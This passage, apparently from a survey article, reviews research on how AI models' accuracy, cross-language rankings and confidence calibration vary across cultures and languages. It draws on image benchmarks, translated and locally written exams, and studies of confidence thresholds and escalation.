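| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Worldwide only | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| English, then worldwide for the last half | 68.1% | 48.3% |
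| Both halves mixed throughout | 69.7% | 48.3% |

Training on worldwide data and then briefly on English data brought ImageNet accuracy back to the English-only level, but kept only 37% of the gain on landmarks. Mixing the data from the start was a better compromise, keeping 80% of the landmark gain and recovering about two-thirds of the ImageNet loss. However, mixing requires training a new model, which takes more than 12 times as much compute as briefly fine-tuning an existing one.

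The conflict between the two tests also depends on the size of the model. *Meta CLIP 2*, a 2025 method for training on worldwide data, produced a large model that beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8 points on ImageNet. According to slides presenting the method, smaller models still lost some English performance when they trained on other languages. Small models seem to lack the capacity to learn both the English and non-English data, while larger ones can, so the conflict doesn't look inherent.

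*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) also supports using worldwide data, based on a different collection. Translating all the captions into English before selecting the best 30% of examples raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa, compared with selecting from the untranslated captions. Accuracy rose in every region, including Europe, so the extra variety did not make recognition worse on Western pictures.

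Simply adding more training data has helped less with pictures from poor households. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) increased the number of different training examples from 10 billion to 100 billion while using the same amount of computing. Their largest model gained 0.7 points on ImageNet and 5.4 points at identifying where Dollar Street pictures came from. But it gained only 1.2 points at naming the objects in them, and its income gap narrowed only from 33.0 to 32.1 points. For one of the three model sizes, the income gap grew slightly, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect on such gaps as an improvement.

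Developers use automatic filters to remove low-quality examples from training data. In tests, a filter based on CLIP improved results on Western benchmarks but worsened them on the cultural ones. A filter that learned to judge pictures from Western data may discard the examples that would help the next model recognise objects from other cultures.

### Different seeds or different data?

If underspecification caused these failures, copies of one model that score the same on ImageNet should score differently on pictures from elsewhere. Pouget and colleagues' three copies per dataset seem at first to fit this, with wider 95% intervals for landmark accuracy (±0.5 to ±1.3 points) than for ImageNet accuracy (±0.2 to ±0.3 points).

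But the landmark test is much smaller than ImageNet's, which has 50,000 images. The ratio of the noise in the two scores is roughly:

- √(50,000 / 1,542) = 5.7

Landmark scores should therefore vary nearly six times as much even if the seed has no special effect on landmarks. The intervals were two to seven times as wide, about what the size of the test would produce. Three copies are too few to rule out a real effect of the seed, but the 5.6-point gap between the two datasets is much larger than any difference between seeds, so most of the failure on landmarks comes from the data.

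The household results show the same pattern. All six systems that DeVries and colleagues tested did worse on photos from poor homes, and Gustafson and colleagues found similar weaknesses in networks with very different designs.

Underspecification could still determine which families get wrong answers, because retrained copies of a model can make different mistakes, as copies of ResNet-50 did on ObjectNet. None of the household studies compared enough copies home by home to test this.

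### Regional dishes and countries of origin

Dollar Street and the landmark test measure whether a model can name what is in a picture. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a benchmark of heritage sites in the Philippines, cites an earlier argument that such collections mainly measure recognition rather than cultural understanding. Newer tests for vision-language models therefore use questions about what an object means or where it belongs.

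In *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on pictures of food and cooking. Models that scored above 94% on standard multiple-choice questions scored at most 56% when asked which Chinese regional cuisine a dish belonged to, although both kinds of question offered four options. The models scored 7 to 18 points higher when given the dish's name instead of a picture.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned about the cuisines but can't use this knowledge when interpreting images. Some dish names may reveal the region, which would explain part of the difference. Still, more text about Chinese food would probably help these models little. They need examples that connect a dish's appearance with what they have already learned about it from text.

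When models are tested country by country, their accuracy does not divide neatly between the West and everywhere else. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini on 100 photographs from each of 211 countries, asking where each was taken. The last column gives the results when the models chose between the correct country and four random wrong ones.

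| Region | Open question | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 85.5% |
| North America | 41.9% | 80.2% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 77.5% |
| Central Africa | 11.8% | 68.2% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 68.0% |

The gap between South Asia and Central Africa was 37 points with the open question and 17 with five options. The models could often rule out the wrong countries but did not name the right one without a list. A benchmark with only multiple-choice questions would show less than half of this gap. Kadiyala and colleagues found no consistent bias towards the West, and suggest that the models favour countries that appear often in their training data, such as India and the United States.

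Region averages like these also depend on geography, because a country is easier to identify in a region with a few large, distinctive countries than in one with many small neighbours that look alike. Central Africa's low score may therefore partly reflect a harder task.

In *CultureVLM*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) got a different ranking when they asked 16 models about specific foods, festivals, landmarks and other cultural items from 188 countries. The models did best on the Americas and worst on Asia and Africa. Models can therefore do well on Asia in one test and poorly in another, depending on whether they have to name a country or explain what they see. Fine-tuning on more of these items narrowed the gaps, and some of the improvement carried over to continents that were not in the fine-tuning data. One would expect this if the main problem is missing data.

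### Ramen near the Eiffel Tower

Real scenes often mix cultures. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used image generators to place 247 dishes from 30 countries in front of streets and landmarks from around the world. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name each dish and the country it is most closely associated with. Adding a background lowered accuracy in naming the country by about 14 points, much more than adding a second dish did. Across all the mixed scenes, an average of 15% of answers switched to the country of the added dish or background.

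This problem seems similar to that of the wedding detector that relied on the white dress. In ordinary photographs, a dish and the street behind it usually come from the same country, so a model can use either to get the right answer. The mixed scenes, which pair a dish with a street from another country, show that the models rely heavily on the street.

However, the problem may be closer to a structural conflict than to underspecification. Accuracy was highest when the dish and its surroundings came from the same country. In a smaller test with 100 real photographs of meals, the models also did better on a dish next to another from the same country than on the same kind of dish alone. The surroundings carry information, so a model that ignored them would probably do worse on ordinary photographs.

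Telling the models to concentrate on the dish helped a little. Fine-tuning on mixed scenes helped more when the picture had a background, raising one small model's accuracy on single dishes from 5.7% to 8.6%. A developer who wants a model to recognise ramen in Paris has to include mixed scenes in the training data, and may get a slightly lower score on pictures of ramen in Tokyo.

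## Translated exams and locally written questions

The picture tests vary where the pictures come from but usually keep the labels in English. To test language models outside English, developers usually translate an English exam, most often MMLU, which leaves the subject matter largely American or European. A model tested in Bengali still has to answer questions about US history, accounting and law.

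A score on such an exam depends on command of the language, general knowledge such as physics, and knowledge of the places the exam covers. Suppose one model understands 90% of the questions in Swahili and knows the answers to 70%, while another understands 70% and knows the answers to 90%. If understanding and knowledge are independent and neither model guesses, both score 63%, so the score doesn't show whether a model needs more Swahili or more facts.

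Researchers can separate these abilities by changing one thing at a time:

- **Same question, two languages:** the knowledge required stays the same, so a gap points to the language or the translation.
- **Same language, questions from two places:** a gap points to local knowledge, or to one set of questions being harder.
- **Questions with the same answer everywhere, such as arithmetic:** a gap between languages can't come from missing local knowledge.

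### How American is MMLU?

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, worked with 200 annotators to find out how much of MMLU depends on culture. They took 50 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A mark counted if at least half of them agreed. By this measure, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive.

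Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. About 68% of humanities questions were sensitive, compared with about 3% in science and mathematics. Every question in the moral scenarios subject was sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. This wording avoids concept shift by specifying which standards apply, but it means that a Hindi translation tests a model's knowledge of American moral standards.

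The full benchmark covers 42 languages, including English, and combines professional, volunteer and machine translations. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on all the annotated questions, then separately on the sensitive and neutral ones. On the neutral questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total, or about half a place per model tested.

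Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural content distorts the rankings. But part of the difference between the subsets is arithmetic, because the full score is a weighted average of the other two:

- full score = 0.28 × sensitive score + 0.72 × neutral score
- sensitive score − full score = 0.72 × (sensitive score − neutral score)
- neutral score − full score = −0.28 × (sensitive score − neutral score)

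The gap between a model's sensitive score and its full score is therefore always about 2.6 times the gap between its neutral score and its full score, whatever the questions are about. Randomly splitting the questions into groups of the same sizes would also tend to produce more rank changes in the smaller group.

The subsets also differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while science and mathematics together make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at mathematics but weak in history would do better on the neutral questions even if it were equally accurate on questions about every culture.

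A smaller version of the benchmark avoids the problem of unequal sizes by using 200 questions of each type. Singh and colleagues report that rankings still varied more on the sensitive questions. But with only 200 questions, a score has a standard error of about three points, so models of similar ability can easily swap places by chance.

### Local questions in 31 languages

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) directly compares translated questions with local ones. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 short-answer questions based on popular Wikipedia pages about locally relevant topics. Human translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the other languages' questions into English. The main results cover 11 models and half of the questions.

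GPT-4o's scores on locally written questions and on questions translated from English differed by as much as 22 points within a language. With 250 questions of each kind, the largest of 30 such gaps would typically be about ten points by chance alone, so the choice of questions clearly mattered.

The gaps went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Averaged over the languages, GPT-4o's two scores differed by only 0.35 points, and all 11 models ranked in the same order on both kinds of question. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages need work.

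Some of the gaps reflect how hard the questions were. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all the languages, and the researchers suspect its writers asked easier questions. The English translations help check this. Bengali ranked 26th when models answered its questions in Bengali but fourth when they answered the same questions in English, so the main problem was probably the language.

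For most languages, however, models did better on local questions in the local language than in English. Of the questions they answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, even the best models answered only 46% correctly in both. A model can therefore have learned a fact and still fail to produce it in another language.

The format of an answer can also affect the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. In another benchmark, GPT-4o's score in Uzbek rose by 17.2 points when the researchers raised its answer limit from 50 tokens to 512. The model had been explaining the context before giving its choice.

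### Exams from 52 countries

The Uzbek result comes from *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 197,243 multiple-choice questions from school, university and licensing exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. GPT-4o answered about 77% of the tested sample correctly. In Greek, its accuracy was 71.3% overall but 54.1% on medical licensing questions. Medical exams may be harder than other exams everywhere, so this gap doesn't prove that GPT-4o lacked Greek medical knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that their regional labels depend on the subject and so can't be separated from its difficulty.

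Some history exams cover a region and others cover the world. GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language that had both, except Telugu. This comparison holds the subject and the language constant, so it is better evidence of a gap in local knowledge, although the regional exams may require more detailed knowledge.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this benchmark, can separate language from local knowledge more directly. It collects more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, each with an English translation, and sorts them into four types. The table gives accuracy in the local language, then on the English translation.

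| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere (physics) | 81.1% / 75.5% | 78.7% / 76.0% | 77.0% / 76.0% | 64.3% / 71.6% |
| Answer varies by place (speed limits) | 77.7% / 69.7% | 76.2% / 71.6% | 75.9% / 67.7% | 54.6% / 58.2% |
| Widely documented local fact | 86.4% / 81.7% | 86.1% / 82.5% | 83.3% / 82.2% | 62.7% / 72.6% |
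| Fact found mainly in local sources | 75.2% / 63.3% | 72.5% / 63.4% | 67.0% / 60.8% | 43.1% / 45.1% |

Every model tested was less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones. The frontier models' accuracy dropped by an average of 14.5 points. Poor command of the local language can't explain their drop, because they did better in that language than in English. The smaller Qwen model did worse in the local language on every type of question, so it seems to have a language problem as well.

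The English scores may be too low because GPT-5.5 translated the questions and people did not check all of its translations. Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English even on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as physics questions, which shouldn't be harder in English than in 91 other languages. On facts found mainly in local sources, it scored 11.9 points lower in English. The difference of about 6 points between these two drops may be specific to local knowledge, although local terms may also be harder to translate.

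GPT-5.5 also assigned the types, and human labellers agreed with it on 76% of a sample. To assign the last type, it had to judge whether major English sources document a fact, so that type partly selects facts that a model trained mostly on English would be unlikely to know. The 14.5-point drop is a fair measure of how models handle such facts, but not of how often users ask about them.

On 13.6% of the questions about local facts, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. Missing training data is the most likely explanation, although a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

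Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of them, so the overall ranking was a better guide to individual languages than it would seem from the count of 36.

### Can a translated exam replace a local one?

Good models tend to do well on every test, so two exams can rank models similarly even if they measure different things. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tried to allow for this. They tested 29 models on MMLU translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, and on seven sets of questions written in those languages. They then predicted each model's local score in two ways:

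- controls: model size + score on a reading test in the same language
- controls + translated exam: the same two measures + score on translated MMLU

If the second prediction is better, the translated exam contains information about the local score that model size and reading ability don't. In the table, rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. The last column gives the extra share of variation in local scores that the translated exam explains.

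| Local test | Rank agreement | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8% |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% |

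A tau of 0.89 means the two tests rank about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order, and a tau of 0.51 means they do so for about three in four. The first four gains in the last column were robust. The Danish result and the second Estonian result were less stable, and the gain for facts about Sweden was not statistically significant.

The translated exam was most useful when the local exam covered similar school or university subjects. It was still somewhat useful for the Norwegian quiz, which consists largely of questions about Norway, so cultural content alone did not make it useless. The poor result for facts about Sweden may be due to the answer format, because this was the only test on which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

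Within translated MMLU, the sensitive and neutral questions gave nearly the same ranking, with a tau of 0.91 to 0.94. This is further reason to doubt that MMLU's cultural content changes the ranking of models much. But the 29 models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion weights, and tests that give similar rankings across so wide a range may still differ on which of the leading models is best.

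*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger ranking changes among leading models. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 short-answer questions about history, customs, beliefs, language and cultural products in 11 language groups. The researchers compared models' results on these questions with their results on SimpleQA, an English test of factual knowledge. One version of Qwen 3.5 fell from second place to eighth, while a version of GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third.

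To see whether language explained the low scores, the researchers also translated the questions into English. Accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 25.5%, and was 25.9% when the model could search the web in the original language. They found direct English evidence for just 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from missing knowledge.

The rankings need more caution. While building the test, the researchers flagged questions that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or Doubao answered correctly in more than three of five attempts, and could then revise or replace them. This may have made the test harder for those model families than for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first with 68.7 points, also judged the answers.

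MultiLoKo found no ranking changes and MSQA found several, but the results are compatible. MultiLoKo used the same kind of question for both rankings and averaged over 30 languages, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. MSQA and SimpleQA differ in language, subject and construction, so their rankings are more likely to diverge.

### Mistakes in the translation

A low score on a translated exam may also reflect a bad translation. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) examined EU20, a set of five English benchmarks machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. They counted an error if at least two of three language models found the same kind of error.

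Only 66.3% of the MMLU translations were free of errors. The figure was 72.6% for ARC, a set of short science questions, and 19.3% for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best continuation of a passage. Depending on the language, roughly 15% to 32% of MMLU questions had an accuracy error, and the judges considered 82% of those errors serious enough to impair the meaning. Some translations were also missing all their answer options.

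These rates depend on automated judges and may be too high. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, cite a much lower error rate of up to 2.3%, from a manual check of translations with unexpectedly low quality scores. That check could have missed errors in translations that scored well, so the true rate is uncertain. Barth and Rehm also point out that one badly translated option can change a whole multiple-choice question.

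If errors are common, they could explain a large gap between languages. Suppose a model scores 80% in English, understands Latvian perfectly, and has to guess on the 20% of questions that the translation has ruined. With four options per question, its Latvian score is:

- 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 25% = 69%

The 11-point gap would then come entirely from the translation. The EU20 study didn't measure the effect on models' scores, but MultiLoKo did by comparing human and machine translations of the same questions. Machine translation lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score by 4.4 points and its score in one language by 21.6. The models still ranked almost identically on the two sets of translations, with a correlation of 0.97.

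Translation errors are therefore a good explanation for some gaps between languages but a poor one for changes in ranking. They also can't explain low scores on questions that native speakers wrote and models answered in the original language.

Machine translation can raise scores too. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on Yoruba questions translated by machine than on those translated by people. They suggest that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, the machine-translated exam is closer to the training data than real Yoruba is.

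Better translation tools should reduce the errors, and *Recovered in Translation* (2026) notes that frontier language models already outperform the older tools behind some widely used benchmarks. But even a perfect translation of the exam would still cover American subject matter. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends using translated tests to compare languages and locally written tests to measure local knowledge.

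### Scores that developers publish

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports results on Global MMLU for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. This is a translated exam, and each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. Anthropic used the same scale for earlier models, which took a professional translation of MMLU:

| Language | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
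|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 95.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 79.7% | 52.7% |

The larger models lost very little of their English score in Hindi or Bengali but about a fifth of it in Yoruba. These relative figures understate the loss because models can get some answers right by guessing. On a four-option exam, a model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + 0.25 × (1 − k). If Haiku 4.5 scored 85% in English, its Yoruba score would be about 45%. Without guessing, it could then answer 80% of the questions in English and 26% in Yoruba, about a third as many.

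Relative scores measure how well a model's performance on one exam carries over to another language. Both versions of the exam contain the same largely Western questions, so a relative score of 98% in Spanish is not evidence that a model knows Bolivian law. The INCLUDE-2.0 results for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 measure local knowledge better because the questions come from local exams. Academic researchers ran that test on older models than those in Anthropic's current table.

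### Two models with the same average

Suppose half the questions on a test concern Europe and North America and half concern West Africa. Model A is right on 85% of the first half and 55% of the second, and model B on 65% and 75%. Both average 70%, but a company in Accra should choose B. If a test instead has 85% of its questions about Europe and North America, close to the share among MMLU's regional questions, the scores become:

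- model A: 0.85 × 85% + 0.15 × 55% = 80.5%
- model B: 0.85 × 65% + 0.15 × 75% = 66.5%

The company would then see a 14-point lead for the model that is worse for its users.

Seed 2.1 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar main scores on MSQA, at 50.4 and 49.0. This score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it answers.

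| Language | Seed 2.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 45.2 | 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 45.2 | 61.3 |
| French | 57.0 | 68.9 |
| Russian | 57.5 | 30.8 |
| Thai | 45.9 | 16.9 |
| Chinese | 50.7 | 11.3 |

Claude may have scored low because it often declined to answer, rather than because it lacked knowledge. It gave no definite answer to 38.8% of the questions overall, compared with 2.8% for Seed, but was right more often when it did answer (64.5% against 51.1%). Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai. A new version is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge, so it may have declined to answer more often in those languages. A user in Bangkok still gets fewer answers, but the developer might be able to fix this without collecting any Thai data.

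Underspecification in the strict sense requires models that the same training pipeline could have produced, so neither this pair nor the ranking changes show it. The models in these rankings differ in training data, size and fine-tuning, any of which could explain why one does better in Korean and another in Thai. On MSQA's 84 French questions, a model trained with a focus on French answered 11 correctly (13.1%), while a general multilingual model of the same size answered three (3.6%). This suggests that training data explains the difference, but the sample is small.

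None of these exam studies trained the same model several times to test whether copies with equal scores on a translated exam diverge on local questions. Keung and colleagues' copies of multilingual BERT diverged in French, which suggests that copies could also diverge on local questions. Every model tested on INCLUDE-2.0 was weak on facts found mainly in local sources, which suggests that missing data is the main cause of this weakness.

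## Model confidence across languages

Ovadia and colleagues found that models' confidence fell less than their accuracy on blurred photographs. Researchers have since tested whether language models' confidence falls in languages where the models are less accurate, mostly by translating questions and keeping the same answer key. These tests measure covariate shift, so they don't show how confident models are when the right answer differs between places.

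### Four ways to read a model's confidence

- Answer probabilities: the model gives every possible next word a probability. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the option letters, rescale them to add up to one, and use the largest.
- Agreement between repeated answers: researchers ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output. If seven answers are B, the confidence in B is 70%.
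- Stated percentages: the prompt asks for a number along with the answer.
- Verbal hedges: the model writes "I think" or "definitely", and researchers convert the phrase into a number by asking people how sure it sounds.

Ten answers from one model are not equivalent to a deep ensemble, because the model may repeat the same wrong answer ten times if it learned that answer in training, while a copy trained from another seed might have given a different one.

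*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the four methods on 23 versions of open models, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Answer probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst. The models tended to state multiples of five, and their stated confidence in the best of four options was sometimes below 25%, the chance that a random guess is correct.

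When the models wrote answers without seeing any options, their hedges were better calibrated than their word probabilities, though both were poor (expected calibration errors of 0.490 and 0.537, respectively). In free text, word probabilities partly measure how predictable the phrasing is.

Averaged across models and methods, calibration was better in English than in the other six languages, although the difference between English and French was not statistically significant. Calibration still varied by language after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. All seven languages have plenty of training data, so the study doesn't cover the languages in which models make the most mistakes.

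### Confidence falls half as far as accuracy

Decision models are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each of several options, such as the departments that could receive a message. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. The table gives average changes from English in percentage points. The last column uses the confidence threshold above which a model's English answers were 95% accurate, applied unchanged to the other languages.

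| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

The error rate among accepted answers was 10% in Tamil, double the 5% in English, even though the models accepted fewer answers in Tamil (80%, compared with 85%). Some tasks had larger problems than the averages show. Confidence fell 8.4 points less than accuracy on Tamil knowledge questions, and 11.6 points less on Swahili safety questions.

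The true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English items, and machine translations are easier for the models than human ones. On Tamil reading questions, accuracy fell from its English level by 15.3 points with human translations but only 6.2 points with machine translations of the same items.

This growing overconfidence resembles the image results, but some language models are underconfident instead. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured the calibration of eight model families on translated exam questions in 15 languages and reading questions in 122. On the exam questions, Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages, where it was underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including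 English. On a separate set of these questions, Llama 3's average confidence was 36.0% and its accuracy was 43.2%, while Aya's were 76.9% and 48.8%. Lowering confidence whenever the text isn't English would therefore make some models' calibration worse, even though it would help others.

### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, mostly in languages with plenty of data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on three small models, using one benchmark in 29 languages and another, Global MMLU, in 42. The table gives accuracy and ECE on Global MMLU for one of the tuning datasets.

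| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Tuned with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 32.6%, 0.051 | 37.2%, 0.317 | 37.0%, 0.044 |
| Mistral (7B) | 35.4%, 0.041 | 37.2%, 0.053 | 37.4%, 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 43.1%, 0.023 | 43.9%, 0.071 | 43.8%, 0.032 |

After tuning, the models were more confident in low-resource languages, with little or no gain in accuracy. In Yoruba, for example, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not. Ordinary training pushes a model to put all its probability on the right answer, and this tendency seems to carry over even to languages in which the model has learned nothing new.

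Label smoothing weakens that push by training the model towards less extreme probabilities. With K possible answers and a smoothing rate β, the targets are:

- right answer: 1 − β + β/K
- each wrong answer: β/K

With four answers and β = 0.1, label smoothing sets the training target to 0.925 for the right answer instead of 1, and to 0.025 for each of the others. Huang and colleagues applied it only to the tuning data, so it required no examples in low-resource languages. It helped less on the 29-language benchmark, where Llama's ECE fell only from 0.159 to 0.153.

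Du and colleagues report that label smoothing raised their decision models' overconfidence relative to English from 1.1 to 1.8 points, but they treat differences below one point on this measure as noise. The two studies also measured different things. If smoothing lowers confidence equally in every language, it can reduce the average ECE without narrowing the gap between English and Tamil. It would also worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

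### What one threshold costs

A fixed confidence threshold can fail users without producing many errors. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou et al., 2026) tested three commercial decision services on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. In the simulated application, the service handled a request automatically if its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed it to a person. When a user asked for the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the right action in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer.

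Overall, GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of English requests automatically, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Some of this difference is justified, because the model was less accurate in most other languages. But even among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. The share of all requests that a model gets right but still sends to a person is:

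- accuracy − share handled automatically × accuracy of those answers
- in English: 78% − 59% × 94.9% = 22%

In Swahili it was 32%. This problem did not show up in GPT-6 Luna's ECE, which in every language was within 1.8 points of its English value. A model that is right less often in Swahili should be less confident there, so it can be well calibrated in both English and Swahili and still make Swahili speakers wait more often.

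Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language doesn't remove the inequality. When Yao and colleagues chose each threshold to allow 5% errors, the share of requests the services handled was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than the average for other languages. In Du and colleagues' tests of decision models, restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers.

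Translating requests into English before classifying them helped more. At the 0.9 threshold, it reduced the average gap on requests answered correctly in both languages to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. But when error rates were matched at 5%, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points.

The original requests were in English, so translating them back may have been unusually easy. But in a smaller test with requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages in those languages, human translations into English also passed the threshold 25.0 to 33.4 points more often than the originals.

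### Better calibration without better ranking

Developers can correct confidence with labelled examples from each language. Du and colleagues used 500 per language for temperature scaling, which lowered the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. The temperature that suited English left the models underconfident by 2.1 points in the other languages. Setting a usable threshold took far fewer labels. With a target of 95% accuracy, 50 labels per language gave 93.7% accuracy on new items, and 200 gave 94.7%.

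Zhou and colleagues propose a different fix that uses the model's intermediate layers. A language model passes text through a series of layers, 32 in the versions of Llama 3 and Aya they studied, and normally gives its answer from the last one. They calculated how much probability each earlier layer gave to that answer. Calibration improved all the way to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, perhaps because the final layers adapt the output to English.

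LACE averages the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer, choosing them separately for each language. On the exam questions, it reduced Llama 3's ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%. Adding isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, reduced it further to 3.1%.

Isotonic regression on the last layer alone gave an ECE of 20.2%, but comparing this with LACE is unfair because the regression used one curve for all languages while LACE used a separate curve for each. Averaging one set of layers for all languages gave an ECE of 11.8%, so about two-thirds of LACE's initial improvement didn't depend on knowing the language.

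Lower calibration error may still not help an application decide which answers to trust. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% in the African languages (chance is 50%).

Grimbly then calculated the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with the most confident, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, but it would have been 50.8% if confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly. A separate correction for each language lowered the expected calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share stayed at about 7.5% because the correction changed the confidence values without changing their order.

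LACE can change the order because it takes confidence from different layers. For Llama 3, it raised the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one from 64% to 73%, but for Aya the chance stayed at 68%.

Part of the gap between English and African languages may come from difficulty, since confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions in any language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the 82% fell to 54%. When Grimbly selected a harder set of English questions to match the accuracy in the African languages, the gap nearly disappeared. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. Accuracy in the African languages was still lower at almost every level of difficulty, so the experiment can't show whether confidence ranks answers worse in those languages or the questions are harder for the models. Either way,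 the application can't rely on confidence to find the errors.

### Which users reach the larger model

Companies also use confidence to save money, by sending a question to a larger model only when a small one is unsure. Low confidence then gets the user a larger model, whereas with a voice assistant it means waiting for a person. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues simulated this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) with three pairs of models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, sending the larger model the half of all questions on which the small one was least confident.

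The share of questions escalated to the larger model differed between languages by 3 to 30 points, depending on the task and the models. English had the lowest average share, at 44%, compared with 51% to 53% for the other languages. Escalating the same share in every language raised English accuracy by 1.35 points and lowered accuracy in the others by 0.26 to 0.56 points, leaving total accuracy almost unchanged.

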